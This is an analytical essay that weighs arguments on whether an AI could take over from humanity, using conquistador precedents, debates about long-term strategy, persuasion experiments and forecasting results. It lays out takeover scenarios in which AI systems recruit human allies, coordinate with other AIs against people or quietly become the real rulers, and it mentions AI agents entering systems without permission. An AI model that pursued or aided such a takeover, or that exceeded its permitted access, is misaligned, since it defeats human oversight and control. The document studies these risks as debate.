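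Some sceptics reply that intelligence is not magic. Expertium (2025), in *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low*, agrees that no mind can override physics, but points out that some people already do things that look like magic to everyone else. Trevor Rainbolt can tell which country a photograph shows after seeing it for a tenth of a second. Two other examples are relevant to whether people could control an AI. Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán ran his drug empire from prison, and the FBI negotiator Chris Voss persuaded two armed bank robbers to surrender using only a phone.

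Readers found problems with both examples. Guzmán's brother ran the cartel while Guzmán was in prison, and associates brought him suitcases of cash to bribe the staff. In the other example, surrender may well have been in the robbers' own interest. One reader offered a better case, the Russian revolutionary Sergey Nechayev, who won over his prison guards with propaganda and used them to contact a terrorist group outside. He did this without a fortune to bribe them with, though he never escaped.

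Another reader argued that it is normal for a person to have one extreme skill, but an AI might have many at once and run a thousand copies of itself. An exceptional manager, by contrast, can work at most 16 hours a day. A sceptic replied that most of the feats would not give anyone much power. For example, someone who could secretly play chess like an engine would win tournaments but gain little else.

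### Three conquests by small forces

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, a post for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo (2020) describes how small European forces conquered much larger opponents. He argues that a would-be conqueror does not need more power than everyone else combined.

| | Hernán Cortés | Francisco Pizarro | Afonso de Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The Aztec empire, with several million people | The Inca empire, which was much bigger | Ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean |
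| European troops | About 500 at first, 1,000 in the final assault | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Local help | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors | Some Inca generals, then a puppet ruler | Allies from local conflicts |
| Epidemic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time taken | 1519 to 1521 | 1532 to 1572 | 1506 to 1513, by Kokotajlo's account |

Cortés took the Aztec emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled through him. He then defeated a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him, and added the survivors to his army. When the Aztecs drove him out of their capital, he returned with the Tlaxcalans and other local enemies of the empire. Spaniards made up only about one in 80 to one in 200 of the fighters on his side in the final assault.

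Technology helped, but Kokotajlo doubts that it was enough. Armoured soldiers could still be killed, gunpowder was scarce, and in several battles Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He thinks the conquerors also had better strategy and diplomacy, because the Spanish and Portuguese had practised on the Canary Islands and along the African coast.

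On this view, to defeat humanity an AI would need roughly the advantage in cunning that the conquistadors had, not nanotechnology or the ability to persuade anyone of anything. Its intelligence would make up for its lack of experience. Kokotajlo also suggests that the war might be between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers that gradually become its real rulers.

Readers objected that he had underrated disease. He added a caveat that the lesson might hold only in times of chaos and disruption, then withdrew the caveat after reading three long history books. In a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he repeated that his overall opinion had not changed.

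The history supports the caveat more than he allows, since none of the three cases shows a tiny force conquering an empire without an epidemic. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, too late to explain how Cortés captured the emperor. But it killed the next emperor, who had led the Aztecs when they drove the Spanish out. It also weakened the Aztec capital before the final siege, although it killed many of Cortés's allies too. An epidemic probably killed the Inca ruler whose death led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Afonso had no epidemic to help him, but he had the most support from home and the narrowest aim, since he wanted ports and not whole empires.

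Kokotajlo also writes that the conquistadors had few failures, but some were severe. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated on the coast, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them survived. Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513, so he never closed the Red Sea to rival traders.

The comparison is strongest on allies. Cortés could recruit them because many cities resented Aztec rule and did not foresee his later betrayal. People today are divided too, and a government or company might accept an AI's help against a rival. But the Aztecs had no warning about conquistadors, while people have discussed hostile AI for decades. The conquistadors could also live off the land, whereas an AI would at first depend on people for electricity and chips.

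### Long-term plans and human helpers

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman accept for the sake of argument that an AI will one day far outperform today's humans in many fields, but they doubt that it would defeat people who had AI tools of their own. They distinguish short-term goals, such as designing a bridge, from long-term goals, such as setting a country's strategy for the next decade. People can judge a bridge design on its merits, but nobody can judge the strategy until someone has tried it.

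Barak and Edelman argue that people would lose control only if a powerful AI with long-term goals existed and AIs with only short-term goals were much weaker in several key domains. If the short-term AIs were not much weaker, people could use them to secure their computers and monitor other AIs. Barak and Edelman compare a company run by an AI with one whose human chief executive has AI engineers and advisers, and they expect the AI-run company to have little or no advantage.

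Their main reason is that human affairs, like the weather, become unpredictable beyond some horizon, where extra skill no longer helps. They also cite scores from Swedish army entrance tests:

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 |
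| Economists | 1.0 |
| Doctors | 1.2 |

They argue that if quick information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean. The fact that leaders don't is reasonable evidence that other qualities matter too. But chief executives of larger companies score higher, which suggests that the skill matters more in bigger jobs. The data also cover only the narrow range of human ability, so they cannot show how much thinking thousands of times faster would help.

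Barak and Edelman add that long-term strategy is hard to learn by trial and error. If each step of a plan has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, a 100-step plan succeeds about 37% of the time, but a 1,000-step plan only about once in 23,000 attempts. A chess program can go back and try again, which is impossible in the real world. When they wrote, training by trial and error had succeeded mainly in games. Developers have since extended it to mathematics and programming, but the difficulty remains for plans that take years.

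One reader replied that an AI needs to find only one long-term plan that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that none does. Another reply is that an AI could gain ground for years without forecasting those years in detail, if it made better decisions week by week. Cortés knew very little about Mexico when he landed, and he adjusted his plans as he learned. But people with good short-term AIs could also improve their weekly decisions, so this reply doesn't settle who would win.

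Barak and Edelman may well be right to conclude that there will be no "unitary nigh-omnipotent AI system" pursuing long-term goals on its own, but Kokotajlo's scenario does not need one. Unlike Hoel's "Conquer the World", it also does not need an AI that defeats every nation alone.

### Power and intelligence

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, and rejects the idea that it is a separate and potentially superintelligent species. According to Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayanan and Kapoor think power matters more than intelligence when assessing risk, and note that people already gain great capabilities from tools. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor thinks even a capable system has real-world power only through the choices of people and institutions.

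Patel (2026) also distinguishes intelligence from power in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. If intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, he writes, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin's power came largely from the organisation he controlled, and a cleverer person without such an organisation could have done much less.

The distinction counts against any argument that goes straight from high intelligence to control of the world. But intelligence can also help an agent acquire power, as it helped Cortés, and people may hand power to an AI because it does useful work. They may also fail to limit its access, as happened in 2026 when AI agents entered outside organisations' real systems without permission.

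Narayanan and Kapoor also made two predictions that people can test, which a reader quotes on their blog, AI Snake Oil:

- AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools.
- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

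Their reason, as Basis Point Insight explains it, is that these tasks have a high "irreducible error". So much of the outcome depends on things no one can know or control that there is little room to do better than trained humans.

### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how much room there is to improve on human persuasion, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI, and then rated it again. The chats typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants were not told which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

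| Human persuaders | Number | Points gained over the control group | AI's further lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters only with the AI's results in the same experiment. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching consisted of practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written at any point in their earlier chats. They improved by about one point, which could easily be chance. No debater's estimated effect was above the AI's average.

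The AI's lead came mainly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The number of claims predicted how persuasive each group was, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

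This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestion that superiority in one respect can decide a contest. It also makes human oversight look harder. Barak and Edelman expect people to be able to check an AI's explanations, because checking an answer is usually easier than finding one. But in these conversations, how much people suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false. The participants were laypeople with a few minutes and no tools, though, so a team of auditors might do much better.

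In a fourth experiment, the AI and 18 professional canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence over the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of the effects did not last. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the chat. An AI that needed lasting support might have to keep talking to people. Persuading someone to open a door would require the effect to last only a few minutes, but nobody in these experiments had to do anything forbidden or make a sacrifice.

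### Forecasting human affairs

Professional forecasters were still clearly ahead of AI in 2025. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, their lead over bots on Metaculus's scale grew from 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 to 20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. In February 2026, the platform projected that AI would overtake its professionals by mid-2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that by July some AI models had probably matched superforecasters, people who consistently forecast better than others. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so the AIs were catching up with an old result rather than with people who could respond.

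On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also came second and fifth, and humans third and fourth. The topics included the price of oil, a hantavirus outbreak and restrictions on data centres. The winning bot's developer spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

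The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the cup's forecasts extend only about four months ahead. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, calls such tournaments "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests. He thinks AI's main advantage is doing a week of human research in half an hour. One bot, for example, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. As in persuasion, speed and volume seem to account for much of the gain.

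*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) notes that there is a limit to how predictable social systems are, but nobody knows where it is. A 2015 study described in Hindustan Times suggests that skill can let people forecast much further ahead. In that study, superforecasters judged events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead.

In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) found signs of a ceiling on forecasting accuracy for questions where ForecastBench gives forecasters a market price. By August 2026, 442 forecasters had scored worse than the price, and none had clearly beaten it. The price may be close to the best possible forecast, or the test may be too weak to detect small improvements after allowing for lucky scores among 527 entrants.

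Forecasting for strategy is harder than answering tournament questions, because a strategist needs to know what would happen if someone took a particular action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on such conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse. Experts consulted for the article thought AIs were still behind top superforecasters on these questions.

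### Which predictions the results affect

| Claim | What the results show | What nobody has tested |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor: no meaningful lead at geopolitical forecasting | AI has roughly drawn level with strong forecasters on mixed questions and has won one tournament, so the claim is in doubt but not refuted | A clear lead on geopolitical questions over teams of trained people with simple tools |
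| Narayanan and Kapoor: no meaningful lead at persuading people against their own interest | Nothing direct, since changing an opinion or giving up to £1 to charity need not be against one's interest | Persuading people to do something that clearly harms them |
| Barak and Edelman: scepticism about AI's advantage in "social manipulation" | AI has a clear advantage in text chats with strangers | Guards or officials who know what the AI wants |
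| Barak and Edelman: little advantage in long-term strategy | Almost nothing, because the cup looks only about four months ahead | Plans that take years, against opponents with AI tools |

The persuasion results show that trained humans perform well below what is possible in a text conversation, which weakens the general case for low headroom. They weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's exact prediction less, because people often resist requests that would harm them, and headroom for changing a policy opinion may not carry over to such requests.

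### Where the two sides differ

Yudkowsky, Soares and Kokotajlo think an agent with few resources can obtain more by recruiting people or copying itself. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and institutions to decide how much power an AI gets. An AI's initial lack of resources remains a large handicap if people can reliably refuse it power or take that power back, but the handicap shrinks before any conflict begins if competition pushes companies and governments to keep giving it more.

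They also disagree about the AIs on the human side. Barak and Edelman assume people will have short-term AIs nearly as strong as any hostile one, and that these will do what people want. Kokotajlo thinks one AI slightly better than the others could still win, and he expects AIs to coordinate well with one another. People would lose much of their defence if their own AIs joined the other side.

Finally, they differ on whether a small advantage grows over time. Yudkowsky and Soares write that it can compound extremely quickly. If one side gained 1% a week on its rival, its relative strength would grow about 177-fold in ten years. If unpredictable events wiped out its gains every year, as Barak and Edelman's view of the world would suggest, its relative strength would never grow more than about 1.7-fold.
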